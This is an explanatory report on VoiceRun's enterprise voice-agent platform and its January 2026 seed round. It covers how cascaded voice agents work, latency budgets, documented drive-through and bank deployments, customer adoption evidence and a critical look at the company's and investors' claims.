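# VoiceRun's enterprise voice AI platform and its $5.5 million seed round

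## How an AI agent answers the phone

VoiceRun, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, sells software for building voice agents, programs that hold a spoken conversation and can act during it, for example by booking a table. In a press release on 14 January 2026, it announced the launch of its platform for large businesses and a $5.5 million seed round led by the venture capital firm Flybridge Capital Partners. A seed round is usually the first substantial sum a young company raises from professional investors, who take a share of the company while its product and revenue are still small.

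VoiceRun's early customers use the software for tasks such as phone orders and reservations. When a caller tells a restaurant, "A table for four tonight," most voice agents now in use pass the sentence through three models in a row. A speech-to-text (STT) model turns the audio into text. A large language model (LLM) uses the text to write a reply or select an action. A text-to-speech (TTS) model turns the written reply into audio. Engineers call this chain a cascade.

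### From the phone line to text

The call first reaches a phone carrier, the company that connects the restaurant's number to the telephone network. VoiceRun works with the carriers Twilio, Telnyx and Infobip, and it also accepts calls from a company's own switchboard over SIP, the standard protocol for setting up calls on the internet. The restaurant can keep its existing number. It routes incoming calls to a VoiceRun web address that contains the agent's identifier. When a call arrives, VoiceRun starts a session, and audio flows both ways until the call ends or moves to another line.

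The carrier forwards the caller's voice as a stream of small messages. According to Twilio's *Media Streams* documentation, the audio has one channel with 8,000 samples a second, encoded in mu-law, an old telephone format that stores each sample in eight bits. Audio at that rate carries nothing above 4,000 hertz, which is one reason "s" and "f" are hard to tell apart on the phone. STT models typically take 16,000 samples a second, according to Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025), so software has to convert the stream. The conversion takes a little time and cannot restore the missing frequencies.

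Larger messages also add delay, because a program has to wait for each one to fill before sending it. *Measuring STT Latency*, a guide from the speech recognition company Deepgram, recommends 20 to 100 milliseconds (ms) of audio per message. A 20 ms message holds 160 samples, and a sentence that takes a second and a half to say arrives as 75 messages.

Before any transcription, a small model has to separate the caller's speech from background noise, such as a television in the next room. This step, called voice activity detection (VAD), runs for the whole call and labels each short slice of audio as speech or not speech. LiveKit, which makes a framework for voice agents, puts the delay from good VAD at 10 to 50 ms in *Sequential Pipeline Architecture for Voice Agents*. A detector that is set too strictly cuts off the start of sentences, while one set too loosely passes noise on for transcription.

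The STT model sends out partial text while the caller is still talking. In a sample from VoiceRun's product material, which uses almost the same request, the first message contains the words "I'd like a table for four", and the second repeats them with a full stop and marks the turn as over. A transcription mistake affects every later step. If the transcript reads "a table for five", the LLM will look for five seats because it has no access to the sound.

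End-of-turn detection is a separate step that decides whether the caller has finished and the agent may reply. VAD helps with that decision but is not enough, since a caller may say "a table for four", check with a friend, and then add "tonight". The simplest method ends the turn after a fixed period of silence, and Twilio gives about 500 ms as the usual setting. Other detectors also use intonation or the words themselves, so they wait longer after "a table for..." than after a complete request. If such a detector wrongly predicts that the caller will go on, the caller waits in silence until a backup timer expires.

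### From text to a reservation and a spoken reply

VoiceRun sends the finished text to a function written by the customer's programmers, which usually passes it to an LLM. The LLM also receives the earlier turns of the conversation, instructions, and descriptions of the tools it may use. A tool is ordinary program code with a name and a list of inputs. LiveKit's example of an appointment agent has two tools. One takes a date and returns the free slots, and the other takes a date and a time and makes the booking.

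For the restaurant, the LLM therefore first outputs a tool call containing the name of the availability tool, a party size of four, and today's date. The instructions must supply the date so that the LLM can interpret "tonight". The surrounding program runs the query against the booking system and adds the answer, say 6.15 and 8.30, to the text that the LLM reads. The LLM then writes a reply for the caller to hear, such as "We have a quarter past six or half past eight. Which would you like?" After the caller chooses, the LLM makes another tool call to book the table.

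The customer's function returns the reply to VoiceRun as an instruction to speak it in a chosen voice. A TTS model produces the audio in chunks, software converts it to the telephone format, and the carrier plays it down the line. The model produces audio much faster than the carrier plays it, so the surplus waits in a buffer at the carrier. One second of speech commonly arrives within 100 to 300 ms, according to *Using interrupt to clear buffered audio*, a page from the telephony provider 46elks.

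That buffer becomes a problem when the caller interrupts. Suppose she hears "a quarter past six" and says, "Sorry, there'll be six of us." The system can detect her voice because VAD keeps running while the agent talks. But stopping the TTS model is not enough, because the carrier may already hold several seconds of finished speech. Twilio has a "clear" message that empties the buffer. It also returns markers that let the program work out which parts of the reply had played, so it can correct the conversation history. Otherwise, the LLM would continue as if the caller had heard both times in the reply.

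When a caller interrupts, the agent may have to cancel more than its speech, because the LLM may still be generating text or a tool may still be running. According to VoiceRun's *Event Reference*, new speech from the caller cancels the customer's function if it has not finished. This works when the function is preparing an answer, but it could leave a reservation half made. LiveKit advises developers to block interruptions while a tool performs an action that they cannot undo. Sounds that are not interruptions can also trigger the detector, such as an echo of the agent's own voice or an "mm-hmm" from a caller who wants the agent to continue.

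### What the orchestration layer does

The orchestration layer handles this timing, which none of the three models does. An STT model converts audio to text and a TTS model converts text to audio, and neither has information about what the other is doing. The orchestration layer is the software that moves audio and text between the phone line, the models and the business logic in real time. It tracks the state of the call and starts and cancels each stage. *How Voice Agents Work*, by the speech software maker Picovoice, describes the models as separate processes without a common clock. It warns that without a layer to control timing, agents cut callers off, talk over them, or answer questions that the caller has already withdrawn.

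Distance adds to the difficulty, since a single reply takes at least ten network trips by Twilio's count, two over the public phone or internet connection and eight between the services behind it. The models often run in different companies' data centres, and LiveKit says those providers sometimes have backlogs or outages. An orchestration layer can then send the work to another provider. VoiceRun says its services include this rerouting, the audio connection and a log of every call. The customer writes the restaurant's rules, VoiceRun runs the layer underneath, and most of the models come from other companies.

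The other basic design is the speech-to-speech model, a single model that takes in audio and produces audio without needing a text step in between. It can respond faster and pick up tone of voice, but a company has less to inspect when a call goes wrong.

### How long the caller waits

A 2009 study by Stivers and colleagues, cited by Picovoice, found a median gap of roughly 200 ms between turns in conversation across ten languages. No ordinary cascade gets close to that over a phone line. NVIDIA's *What end-to-end latency should I target for a conversational voice agent* recommends a looser target of under one second from the end of the caller's speech to the first audio of the reply.

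An example report in Deepgram's July 2026 product notice, *Mid-session Listen updates, STT latency, session length limit*, shows how tight that is. It lists 0.12 seconds for STT, 0.34 seconds until the LLM's first token (a word or part of one) and 0.18 seconds for TTS, for a total of 0.64 seconds. These are sample values in documentation, not measurements of real calls. Deepgram's *Latency Report* defines the total as the time from the end of the caller's utterance to the first byte of audio, but the three stages add up to the full 0.64 seconds, which leaves no time for making sure that the caller has finished.

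That wait is not small. VoiceRun's *Speech to Text* documentation gives 300 ms of silence as the platform's default. Deepgram's own estimate for its conversational model, Flux, is 100 to 500 ms. The phone network takes a further share: Twilio's targets are 1,115 ms as the caller experiences the delay and 885 ms inside the platform, a difference of 230 ms. Put together, the figures give this budget for a reply that needs no tool:

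| Step | Time added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Silence before the turn counts as over (VoiceRun default) | 0.30 s | 0.30 s |
| STT (Deepgram example) | 0.12 s | 0.42 s |
| LLM, first token (Deepgram example) | 0.34 s | 0.76 s |
| TTS, first audio (Deepgram example) | 0.18 s | 0.94 s |
| Phone network, both directions (Twilio targets) | 0.23 s | 1.17 s |

The sum is slightly pessimistic because transcription continues during the silence. Some or all of the 0.12 seconds may overlap with the 0.30, which would bring the total down to about 1.05 seconds. Both totals are close to the 1.1 seconds that Twilio gave in November 2025 as a starting point for a plain cascade, not as the best possible result. NVIDIA reports about 0.79 seconds for its reference system, but with only one conversation running at a time. Hugging Face's *The Voice Agent Latency Playbook* reports slower results from tests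 of a working cascade. The median perceived delay was 1.4 seconds, and one reply in twenty took longer than 3.4 seconds, by which time a caller may well have spoken again.

The request for a table takes longer than the budget shows because it needs a tool. The LLM has to produce the tool call, wait for the booking system, and then start again on the spoken answer. If the booking system takes half a second (an assumed figure) and the second pass takes another 0.34 seconds, the wait grows from 1.17 to about 2 seconds. LiveKit describes a gap of more than two seconds as feeling broken. Campbell (2026), in *Understand and improve voice agent latency*, advises telling the caller before the lookup begins or playing a sound during it. For example, the agent could fill the silence by saying "Let me check tonight's tables."

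All these totals depend on streaming, which means that each stage passes on its first output before it has finished the rest. The spoken offer of two times lasts about five seconds. At 46elks' rate, a TTS model would need 0.5 to 1.5 seconds to produce all of it, but with streaming the caller can start listening after 0.18 seconds. Likewise, TTS can start on the LLM's first words before the LLM has written the last ones. LiveKit puts the usual total at one to two seconds or more without streaming and 0.4 to 0.8 seconds with it. It also suggests that the streamed total is close to the time of the slowest stage. That looks too low, because TTS cannot start until the LLM has written some words, and in Deepgram's example the first-output times add up.

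Some systems start the LLM before they are certain the caller has finished. Deepgram sends one signal when the end of a turn is probable, another if the caller carries on, and a third when the end is definite. The program can prepare a reply on the first signal and discard it on the second. In the budget above, that could let up to 0.3 seconds of the LLM's work overlap with the silence. A wrong guess wastes computation, and a developer would want to prevent the LLM from using the booking tool until the turn is definitely over.

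Vendors measure latency differently. Twilio complains that many published figures cover only a platform's internal processing and leave out network delay. VoiceRun's *Latency Metrics* page defines latency as the time from when the user stops speaking to when the first audio is sent to the listener. It divides this into the time to the first transcription, the time until the customer's function first requests speech, and the time to the first audio, plus a small overhead. A slow booking system lengthens the second interval, unless the function has already requested a message telling the caller that the agent is checking.

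### What the call leaves behind

By the time the caller hangs up, her voice, phone number and plans for the evening may have passed through a carrier and three model providers. The risk is modest for a restaurant, but VoiceRun also sells to banks and insurers. These buyers run security reviews because a supplier with access to live calls and internal systems gives attackers another way in. They care about recordings because these contain customers' personal details and may serve as evidence in a dispute. They also ask where the data is kept because the location helps determine which privacy laws apply and whether their own rules allow them to use the service.

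VoiceRun tells enterprise customers that they own the transcripts, recordings and logs, and it offers to run its software inside a customer's own systems. VoiceRun writes in *Speech To Text For Voice Agents In 2026* that where the software runs can decide an enterprise purchase.

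## Why company voice agents stalled after the demo, 2024–2025

When VoiceRun launched its platform, its co-founder and chief executive, Nick Leonard, said many enterprise projects "stall between an impressive demo and a dependable production rollout", but gave no figures (SiliconANGLE, *VoiceRun gets $5.5M in seed funding to give enterprises more control*, 2026). In its funding announcement, VoiceRun blames the way companies were building agents, with "a patchwork of no-code tools, manual evaluation, and human-heavy processes". VoiceRun sells a replacement for that patchwork, so its explanation needs checking against what happened to other companies' agents.

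A demo is a poor guide to how a voice agent will handle real calls. The person giving it usually speaks clearly in a quiet room and asks for things the agent can do, while real callers may have unusual surnames or a television on in the background. To take a reservation, an agent must get perhaps six things right: the party size, date, time, name, phone number and the booking itself. If it gets each one right 97% of the time (an assumed figure) and the errors are independent, it completes about 83% of bookings without a mistake. *Voice Agents*, an overview by the venture capital firm Greylock, lists accents, uncommon names, phone numbers and addresses among the things that agents still got wrong, especially in noisy places.

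Other vendors had the same complaint. Vogent, a startup that had built agents for health insurers and car dealers, called the basic chain of models "a mostly solved problem". It then struggled to make the agents perform well for each customer and "ended up building a lot of band-aids". Vogent was also selling a platform to fix this.

### The tools on sale by 2025

In 2025, a company could create a voice agent in a visual no-code builder or program one. In a no-code builder, an employee lays out the conversation as boxes joined by arrows: greet the caller, ask for the date, check the calendar, confirm. The vendor supplies the models and the phone connection. The main attraction is speed, and the person who knows the refund policy can change the script without waiting for a programmer.

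But the employee can use only the boxes the vendor has built. A restaurant might accept parties of eight only before six o'clock, unless they order the set menu. That rule takes a few lines of code, but the vendor may not have built a box for it. Leonard told TechCrunch in January 2026 that there is "a long tail of millions of examples" of such small requirements that visual tools do not support. He thought no-code agents were quick to make but poor in quality.

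Bland and Retell AI both offered visual editors, though neither fits the no-code label well. Greylock classes Retell as a developer platform, which gives programmers ready-made parts such as tool calling. It classes Bland as a company that delivers a complete agent and works closely with the customer to connect it to internal systems. Buyers of a complete agent get help with the hardest work but probably depend more on the vendor for later changes.

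A developer framework is a library of code that supplies much of the orchestration layer, and the company's programmers write the rest. Two such frameworks, LiveKit Agents and Pipecat, are open source, so anyone can read and change them. Version 1.0 of LiveKit's framework, released in April 2025, included end-of-turn detection for 13 languages, noise cancellation and ways to transfer a call to a person. LiveKit reported that more than 100,000 developers were using its network for over three billion calls a year.

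LiveKit also said that developers commonly wrote out a whole business process, such as admitting a hospital patient, in one long LLM prompt and added some tools. This worked badly, it said, because LLMs could not yet reliably carry out a procedure with many steps. The new version let developers split the procedure into smaller tasks. A loan agent, for instance, could confirm the caller's identity in one task and receive the instructions for discussing the debt only in the next.

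Companies that used a framework still had to host and test the agent, get security approval, and connect the agent to their booking or account systems. Hosting was awkward because each call occupies the agent for an unpredictable time, and LiveKit's own hosting service was only in closed beta in April 2025. LiveKit said in a later funding announcement that it relied on three partner firms for testing and was still exploring how to build simulation into its platform.

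Companies that bought a tool to test their voice agents could still miss many problems. *Testing the Testers* (Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial testing products on a working agent that answers questions about loans. Ten people judged each of 60 recorded conversations on points such as whether the agent repeated itself and whether the call achieved its purpose. The products' automatic verdicts matched the human consensus 86.7%, 75.7% and 62.7% of the time. By the paper's estimate, a tool with the lowest detection rate would miss nearly 40% of real problems. Three of the five authors work for Evalion, whose product ranked first, so the ranking deserves less trust than the general finding that these tools missed many problems.

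VoiceRun placed itself between the builders and the frameworks: its customers write code, and it runs the layer underneath.

### Three deployments that ran into trouble

Two of the best-documented cases come from drive-through restaurants. A drive-through voice agent does much the same work as a phone agent, but the audio problem is engine noise rather than the narrow frequency range of a phone line.

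McDonald's and IBM began testing an automated order taker in 2021, and about 100 restaurants took part, according to Nation's Restaurant News' *McDonald's is ending its AI drive-thru test with IBM*. A 2022 report put its accuracy in the low 80% range, against a target of 95%. In June 2024 McDonald's confirmed that it was ending the trial and told franchisees to expect the system to be shut off by 26 July. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* describes customers' videos in which the system keeps adding orders of chicken nuggets or picks up orders from nearby cars. Unnamed sources told CNBC that it struggled with accents and dialects. IBM said the technology was fast and accurate in demanding conditions, while McDonald's declined to discuss its accuracy.

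The technology's age probably explains much of this, since the trial began a year before ChatGPT was released. Gee Lefevre, then interim chief executive of Presto, which sold a competing product, told The New York Times (2024) that IBM had used the wrong type of AI. He said Presto's success rate was roughly 90% with most clients, and Wendy's said its agent handled 86% of orders without human help. Both figures come from the companies themselves.

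Taco Bell had a much larger deployment, having introduced voice ordering at more than 500 US restaurants since 2023. It had counted two million successful orders by August 2025, when it began to reconsider where to use the technology. Videos of the agent's mistakes had drawn millions of views, according to the BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters*. The man who ordered the waters seemed to crash the system. Another man ordered a large Mountain Dew, and the agent kept asking what he would like to drink with it. Dane Mathews, the chain's technology chief, said people may be better at taking orders when a restaurant is busy. Taco Bell planned to coach its staff on when to let the agent work and when to step in.

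The retreat did not last. *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the chain had the agent at over 890 restaurants in 38 states, through a partnership with the supplier Omilia. In October, an executive at its parent company, Yum! Brands, said the agent was helping to keep staff by making their jobs easier (Rogelberg, 2026, *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate*).

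In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of which it planned to replace with a voice agent on its inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the technology had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

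In August the bank withdrew the 45 cuts and apologised. It told Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to *WIN*, a Finance Sector Union notice to members, management admitted that it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months.

Both sides may have been right about the calls, because an agent can take 2,000 a week while demand grows by more than that. But the bank's figure was weak support for cutting 45 jobs. It works out to about 44 calls a week per person, or nine per working day, so each call would have had to take some 50 minutes to fill 45 full-time jobs. The published accounts of the dispute do not blame the agent for misunderstanding callers.

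### Deployments that worked

Bojangles, a chicken chain, had far less trouble than Taco Bell in the same year. Intouch Insight, a company that sends paid "mystery shoppers" to test restaurants, had them place 120 orders with voice agents at Bojangles, Taco Bell and Wendy's. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* gives the results by chain:

| Chain, 2025 | Visits on which an employee intervened | Shoppers who found ordering "easy and smooth" |
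|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 3% | 67% |
| Taco Bell | 30% | 57% |
| Wendy's | 33% | 23% |

The article favours Hi Auto, which supplies the agent that was used in more than 400 Bojangles restaurants. The samples are also small. The percentages fit 40 visits per chain, so the 3% would be a single visit. Even so, the difference between one visit and twelve or thirteen is too large to attribute to chance. Across the three chains, Intouch Insight (2025) found that the agents were faster than employees had been in its 2024 study, and equally friendly when taking the order.

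The voice agent at the burger chain Checkers & Rally's took more than 11 million orders in 2026, at a rate of 1.1 million a month, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). It handles about as many orders in two months as Taco Bell had counted in two years. Orders that needed help from the crew fell by half between January and December. The agent can also follow a customer who switches from English to Spanish mid-order.

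McDonald's has also returned to voice agents and plans to introduce a new one, Archy, in US restaurants from 2027. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) cites the company's own unaudited accuracy figure of above 90%, which may or may not reach the 95% that McDonald's wanted from IBM.

### Whether people will talk to an agent

A voice agent that works can still fail if callers refuse to use it. Five9, which sells contact-centre software, reported in October 2024 that 75% of consumers would rather get help from "a real human in-person or over the phone". That figure combines in-person help with phone calls, and Five9 took it as a sign that companies should improve their online support. It is weak evidence of whether callers would accept a voice agent that answers at once when the alternative is a long wait for a person.

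A separate Five9 survey from March 2025 found that 56% of consumers preferred the phone for general issues and 74% for complex or urgent ones. Voice agents answer phones too, so these consumers did not necessarily want a human. But 86% also said human connection mattered more to them than a quick response, which is a bigger problem for companies selling voice agents.

People's behaviour can differ from their survey answers. The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel observed behaviour directly in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a natural field experiment conducted during a recruitment firm's ordinary hiring of customer service staff in the Philippines. About 70,000 applicants were randomly assigned an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The agent's interviews led to 12% more job offers,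 18% more job starts and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, and 78% of those with a choice picked the agent.

Job applicants are easier for a voice agent to handle than a bank's customers. Applicants want a job, so they have a reason to be patient. The interviewer also chooses the questions, whereas a customer with a blocked card chooses the subject and expects the agent to do something about it. The experiment is good evidence that people will hold a long conversation with a voice agent, but much weaker evidence about urgent or disputed matters.

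Newer results from restaurants come closer to ordinary customer service. For Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), shoppers placed 120 orders in June and July at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice agents. The agent took at least part of 92 orders and completed 77 of them (84%) from beginning to end. Accuracy was 90.8%, up from 82.5% a year earlier and above the 89.3% average for the 13 chains in the main study. Satisfaction was 94.2%, compared with an average of 93.8% in the main study. Visits took almost exactly as long as those to the same three brands in the main study.

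Those results slightly overstate how well the agents performed. The accuracy figure corresponds to 109 of all 120 visits, so it appears to include the 28 in which the agent didn't take any of the order. Nearly three in ten shoppers had to repeat something, and 21.7% found the exchange difficult. Intouch also pays its shoppers to finish their orders, so the study cannot show how many ordinary customers would give up or ask for a person.

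PYMNTS, citing *QSR Magazine*'s 2026 report on the same three chains, gives a much lower completion rate, with agents completing 40% of orders without an employee's help. Intouch's published counts don't match that figure, since 77 orders are 64% even of all 120 visits.

### Tools, models or the organisation

None of the three troubled deployments quite matches Leonard's description. Taco Bell and the Commonwealth Bank were already using their agents in service before the trouble became public, and the McDonald's trial reached about 100 restaurants. Projects abandoned at the pilot stage rarely make the news, so public cases cannot show how common such failures were. VoiceRun's claim is plausible, and Vogent's experience supports it, but neither company has measured the problem.

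Weak models are the most likely cause at McDonald's, and the rise in accuracy between 2025 and 2026 suggests that better technology has since solved part of the problem. But models cannot be the whole explanation, because employees had to step in ten times as often with Taco Bell's agents as with Bojangles' in the same year. Differences in the menus, the suppliers' software and how the agents were adapted to each restaurant could all have contributed.

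Tools matter most for failures like the Taco Bell order for 18,000 cups of water. A programmer can set a maximum quantity in a line or two of code, and a simulated absurd order would reveal that the limit was missing. VoiceRun's combination of code and automated testing suits such problems. But the reports on Taco Bell do not attribute the failure to a no-code builder, and a good no-code builder could also enforce a maximum.

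Some obstacles lie outside the software. Builders and buyers repeatedly told Greylock that an agent had to meet security, compliance, reliability and quality requirements before going into production. A vendor can supply evidence for a security review, but the customer's own staff have to give the approval. Taco Bell needed rules for when employees should take over. The Commonwealth Bank needed a better forecast of its calls before deciding how many people to keep, which a better way to build the agent would not have provided.

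## The January 2026 launch and seed round

VoiceRun started inside Link Studio, a venture studio in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A venture studio helps create companies, whereas an ordinary venture capital firm mostly invests in existing ones. Dave Blundin, an entrepreneur who has co-founded 23 companies, set up the studio in 2006. Its parent firm, Link Ventures, says 22 companies have launched there. Founders get office space, computing power and advice, and Link Ventures may also invest in their companies.

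Nicholas Leonard, the chief executive, and Derek Caneja, the chief technology officer, founded VoiceRun. According to VentureFizz's *Episode 412*, a podcast interview, Leonard comes from Muncie, Indiana, and competed in the decathlon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He began his career at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, working on the Joint Strike Fighter. He later had his own startup and held senior posts at Jobcase, a job site, and Posh Technologies, which makes AI assistants for banks and credit unions. His work at Posh was the closest to VoiceRun's, since VoiceRun also wants banks as customers.

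VoiceRun was originally called Prim AI. It changed its name when it left the studio, and said in its launch press release that the new name better suited its focus on large businesses. The founders deliberately left "AI" out of the new name.

VoiceRun says two observations led to its product. In *Our Mission*, the founders recall that young AI companies were moving quickly on voice products while established businesses struggled with old systems and strict security rules. They decided to side with the established businesses and called their company "the ally of the incumbent". They had also concluded that a good voice agent took far too much human work to build. Leonard and Caneja wrote that "people are the bottleneck" in the letter VoiceRun published with the funding news.

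### What VoiceRun announced

Flybridge Capital Partners led the $5.5 million round, and RRE Ventures and Link Ventures also invested. VoiceRun planned to spend the money on its products and on sales and marketing. It did not disclose its valuation, revenue, number of customers, or how much each investor contributed. Link's investment is the weakest evidence of the company's prospects, because Link had helped build VoiceRun and already had a reason to support it. Flybridge's decision to lead the round is better evidence that an outside investor saw promise.

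The launch release divides the platform into three layers:

- **Infrastructure and orchestration** is the layer between the phone line and the models. Customers can swap one STT, LLM or TTS model for another. They can run the software in a public cloud, in a virtual private cloud (VPC), which is their own isolated network inside a public cloud, or on their own machines.
- **Developer control** means that customers own the code their programmers write. They keep it in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to software, and can connect it to the company's internal systems without waiting for VoiceRun to add a feature.
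- **Enterprise tooling** records what happens on each call, uses a language model to grade conversations, and generates artificial data for tests. Some of these are regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. VoiceRun's stated aim is to raise accuracy and "containment", the share of calls that an agent completes without passing them to a person.

VoiceRun also offered forward-deployed engineers, its own staff who build and run the agent alongside the customer's team.

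Besides phone orders and reservations, the first customers used the platform for contact centre triage (finding out why someone is calling and routing the call) and lead qualification (asking a potential customer questions to decide whether a salesperson should take over). These are sensible places to start because the calls are short and have few possible outcomes. Mistakes are also likely to do less harm than a wrong answer about an insurance claim. A triage agent that can't tell why someone is calling can transfer the call to a person, and a weak lead wastes a few minutes of a salesperson's time.

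The release names one customer, Tivly, which connects small businesses with commercial insurers. Its co-founder and chief operating officer, Chad Jaquays, said, "VoiceRun took us from zero to production deployment in weeks." He added that VoiceRun's tools showed his team what to improve each week, so accuracy and customer satisfaction kept rising. Jaquays gave no call volume, accuracy figure or comparison with Tivly's earlier results, so his statement offers little evidence of how well the agent works. It is fair evidence that Tivly got past the demo stage, where Leonard said many projects stall.

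Jaquays's "weeks" also differs from the "days" that VoiceRun advertises, but both can be right. VoiceRun says in the release that it cuts weeks or months of building infrastructure to days, and on its website it promises a live agent ready for test calls in that time. Tivly was describing the whole process of reaching regular service, so its figure is more useful to a buyer planning a project.

On the same day, VoiceRun opened an early access programme for independent developers and startups. Until then, only enterprise customers could use the platform. Developers had to apply, and those accepted would get priority support. The company expected to let anyone sign up without an application before the end of 2026.

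Leonard and Caneja justified the programme by forecasting that customers would build billions of voice agents on VoiceRun. They wrote that within "a few short years" the world might have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Two hundred billion would be about two dozen for every person alive. Their count included video game characters and audiobook narrators, which have little to do with answering a bank's phone calls. The forecast explains why VoiceRun, which called itself the ally of the incumbent, also wanted startups, since it could hardly reach billions of agents by signing up large companies one at a time.

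### Between no-code builders and frameworks

In *Enterprise Voice AI*, VoiceRun repeats Leonard's complaint about no-code builders and adds that they make it hard to find out what went wrong on a bad call. It also says that companies that build everything themselves face long projects, awkward phone connections and sudden peaks in demand.

Leonard's answer is to split the work between VoiceRun and its customers. For example, a restaurant's programmer writes the code for its rule about parties of eight, while VoiceRun has to provide enough computing power to answer 40 calls at once on a Friday evening.

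VoiceRun had more competition in that middle ground than its pitch suggests. Its *Enterprise Voice Agent Platform*, a summary of the business, lists Retell AI, Bland AI, Vapi, Synthflow and LiveKit as competitors and contrasts VoiceRun with "no-code tools". But LiveKit isn't a no-code tool, and Retell is only partly one. VoiceRun also says that customers often "graduate" from Bland and Retell to its product, but it doesn't name any of them. Its stronger claim is that it combines code, built-in testing, private installation and engineers who help with the work. A company could get most of these elsewhere, though perhaps from several suppliers.

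Leonard and Caneja compare their product to a factory, or "foundry". On an assembly line, each item passes through the same stations, and the manufacturer gains by improving them. VoiceRun's equivalent is a repeated cycle of writing a voice agent, testing it on simulated calls, grading the results and making changes. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code, can do this work with or without a developer checking it.

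The comparison works for the tools, because many customers can share the same testing software, but less well for the agents. A car factory makes thousands of copies of one design, while a bank and a pizzeria need agents with different rules and connections to different systems, and somebody at each has to decide what the agent may do. VoiceRun's forward-deployed engineers do part of this work by hand, so if people are the bottleneck, the company has not yet removed it. The bottleneck could still ease if every project leaves behind code and tests that make the next one quicker, but VoiceRun had published no figures on that at launch.

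### The investors' case

Flybridge, RRE and Link Ventures hold shares in VoiceRun and profit if it grows, so their praise is a form of advertising. The reasons they give for it are more useful because an outsider can check them.

Chip Hazard, the Flybridge co-founder who led the investment, argues that voice is the best interface for many AI applications. Speech needs no app and leaves the hands free, but it is slow for comparing many options. A diner can skim a menu of 60 dishes on a screen in under a minute, while a voice agent would need several minutes to read it aloud. VoiceRun's early business depends on the narrower claim that many people will keep phoning companies, which Five9's surveys support.

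Hazard also says that companies face "a paralyzing build vs. buy decision" and that VoiceRun is the missing piece. But VoiceRun's customers have to do some of both, because they need programmers to build the agent and they pay VoiceRun for the layer underneath. In an October survey of marketing technology leaders, Gartner (2025) found that half thought their organisations lacked the technical and data systems needed for AI agents. A company in that position may well prefer to buy a finished agent, though the survey covered marketing rather than call centres.

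Another Flybridge partner made a broader argument in Lynx Collective, a newsletter. As a business grows, it can no longer afford to have a person answer every call, so it pushes customers towards queues and support tickets until they learn not to ring. Voice agents could answer every call, in any language, without the business hiring in proportion. This argument is weakest on demand, because if ringing becomes quick and pleasant, more people will ring, and some will have problems that only an employee can solve. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia found that its voice agent could handle some calls while the total kept rising. A growing business would probably still need fewer new employees than before, but it would save less than one might expect from the number of calls the agents answered.

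The newsletter also presents VoiceRun as more than a customer service tool ("They are not optimizing support workflows"), although the three early uses are ordinary sales and support tasks. Restaurants, for example, took bookings by phone long before voice agents existed. This need not be a weakness for the business, because a restaurant can count completed bookings but would struggle to measure whether customers feel differently about it. The partner adds that everyone at Flybridge independently reached the same conclusion about the deal. That shows enthusiasm within one firm, whose partners had presumably seen much the same information.

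RRE made its case for VoiceRun in *Owning the Code* (2026), an episode of its own podcast, RRE POV, recorded with Leonard and released five days after the launch. The podcast features companies RRE has invested in. In the episode, RRE introduces VoiceRun as the world's fastest and most extensible voice agent platform but gives no measurements to support the claim.

The more substantial premise is that large enterprises, not startups, are driving the real adoption of voice AI, and that they want control. There is good evidence that they want control. In a September survey of the people in charge of companies' software, Gartner (2025) found that 74% saw AI agents as a new way for attackers to get in. Only 19% had high or complete trust in their vendor's ability to protect them from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Activant Capital (2025), another investment firm,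 similarly concluded that enterprise buyers of voice agents had put control before speed because they feared damage to their brands and found the systems hard to connect.

But cautious customers adopt voice agents slowly. Activant had expected the agents to replace human staff rapidly, but found that companies mostly used them to assist staff. A large bank may take many months to approve a supplier and then allow the agent to handle only a few kinds of call. That delay is a serious risk for a startup relying on seed money, even if the bank eventually signs.

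RRE also stresses the value of owning the code. The customer owns the rules it writes, but those rules sit inside a program that accepts VoiceRun's events and returns instructions in VoiceRun's format. A restaurant that left could take its rule about parties of eight with it, but it would have to rewrite the connections around that rule and find another company to run the layer underneath. Owning the code still makes leaving easier than it would be with a visual builder, where the conversation may exist only in the vendor's editor.

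### The 85% forecast

VoiceRun supports its case for control with a statistic: "85% of enterprises expected to use AI agents by the end of 2025." VoiceRun published the release two weeks after that date and gave no source for the figure.

Companies that sell AI or marketing services had been repeating the number on their websites for most of 2025. The closest wording is from Warmly, which sells software to sales teams and wrote that about 85% of enterprises were "expected to implement AI agents by the end of 2025". It listed Litslink, a software contractor, among the sources for its market figures.

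The earliest traceable version of the 85% figure is in Litslink's *AI Agents Statistics*, a marketing post from 6 March 2025. Litslink wrote that 85% of enterprises "will use" AI agents in 2025, without naming a survey or a forecaster. Later in the post, it wrote that 85% "are planning to adopt" them, which is a different claim because many plans are never carried out. Litslink also gives conflicting figures for the 2025 AI agent market, $150 billion in one passage and $7.63 billion in another. Its examples of agents include Siri and Tesla's Autopilot, a definition so broad that almost any company might qualify as a user.

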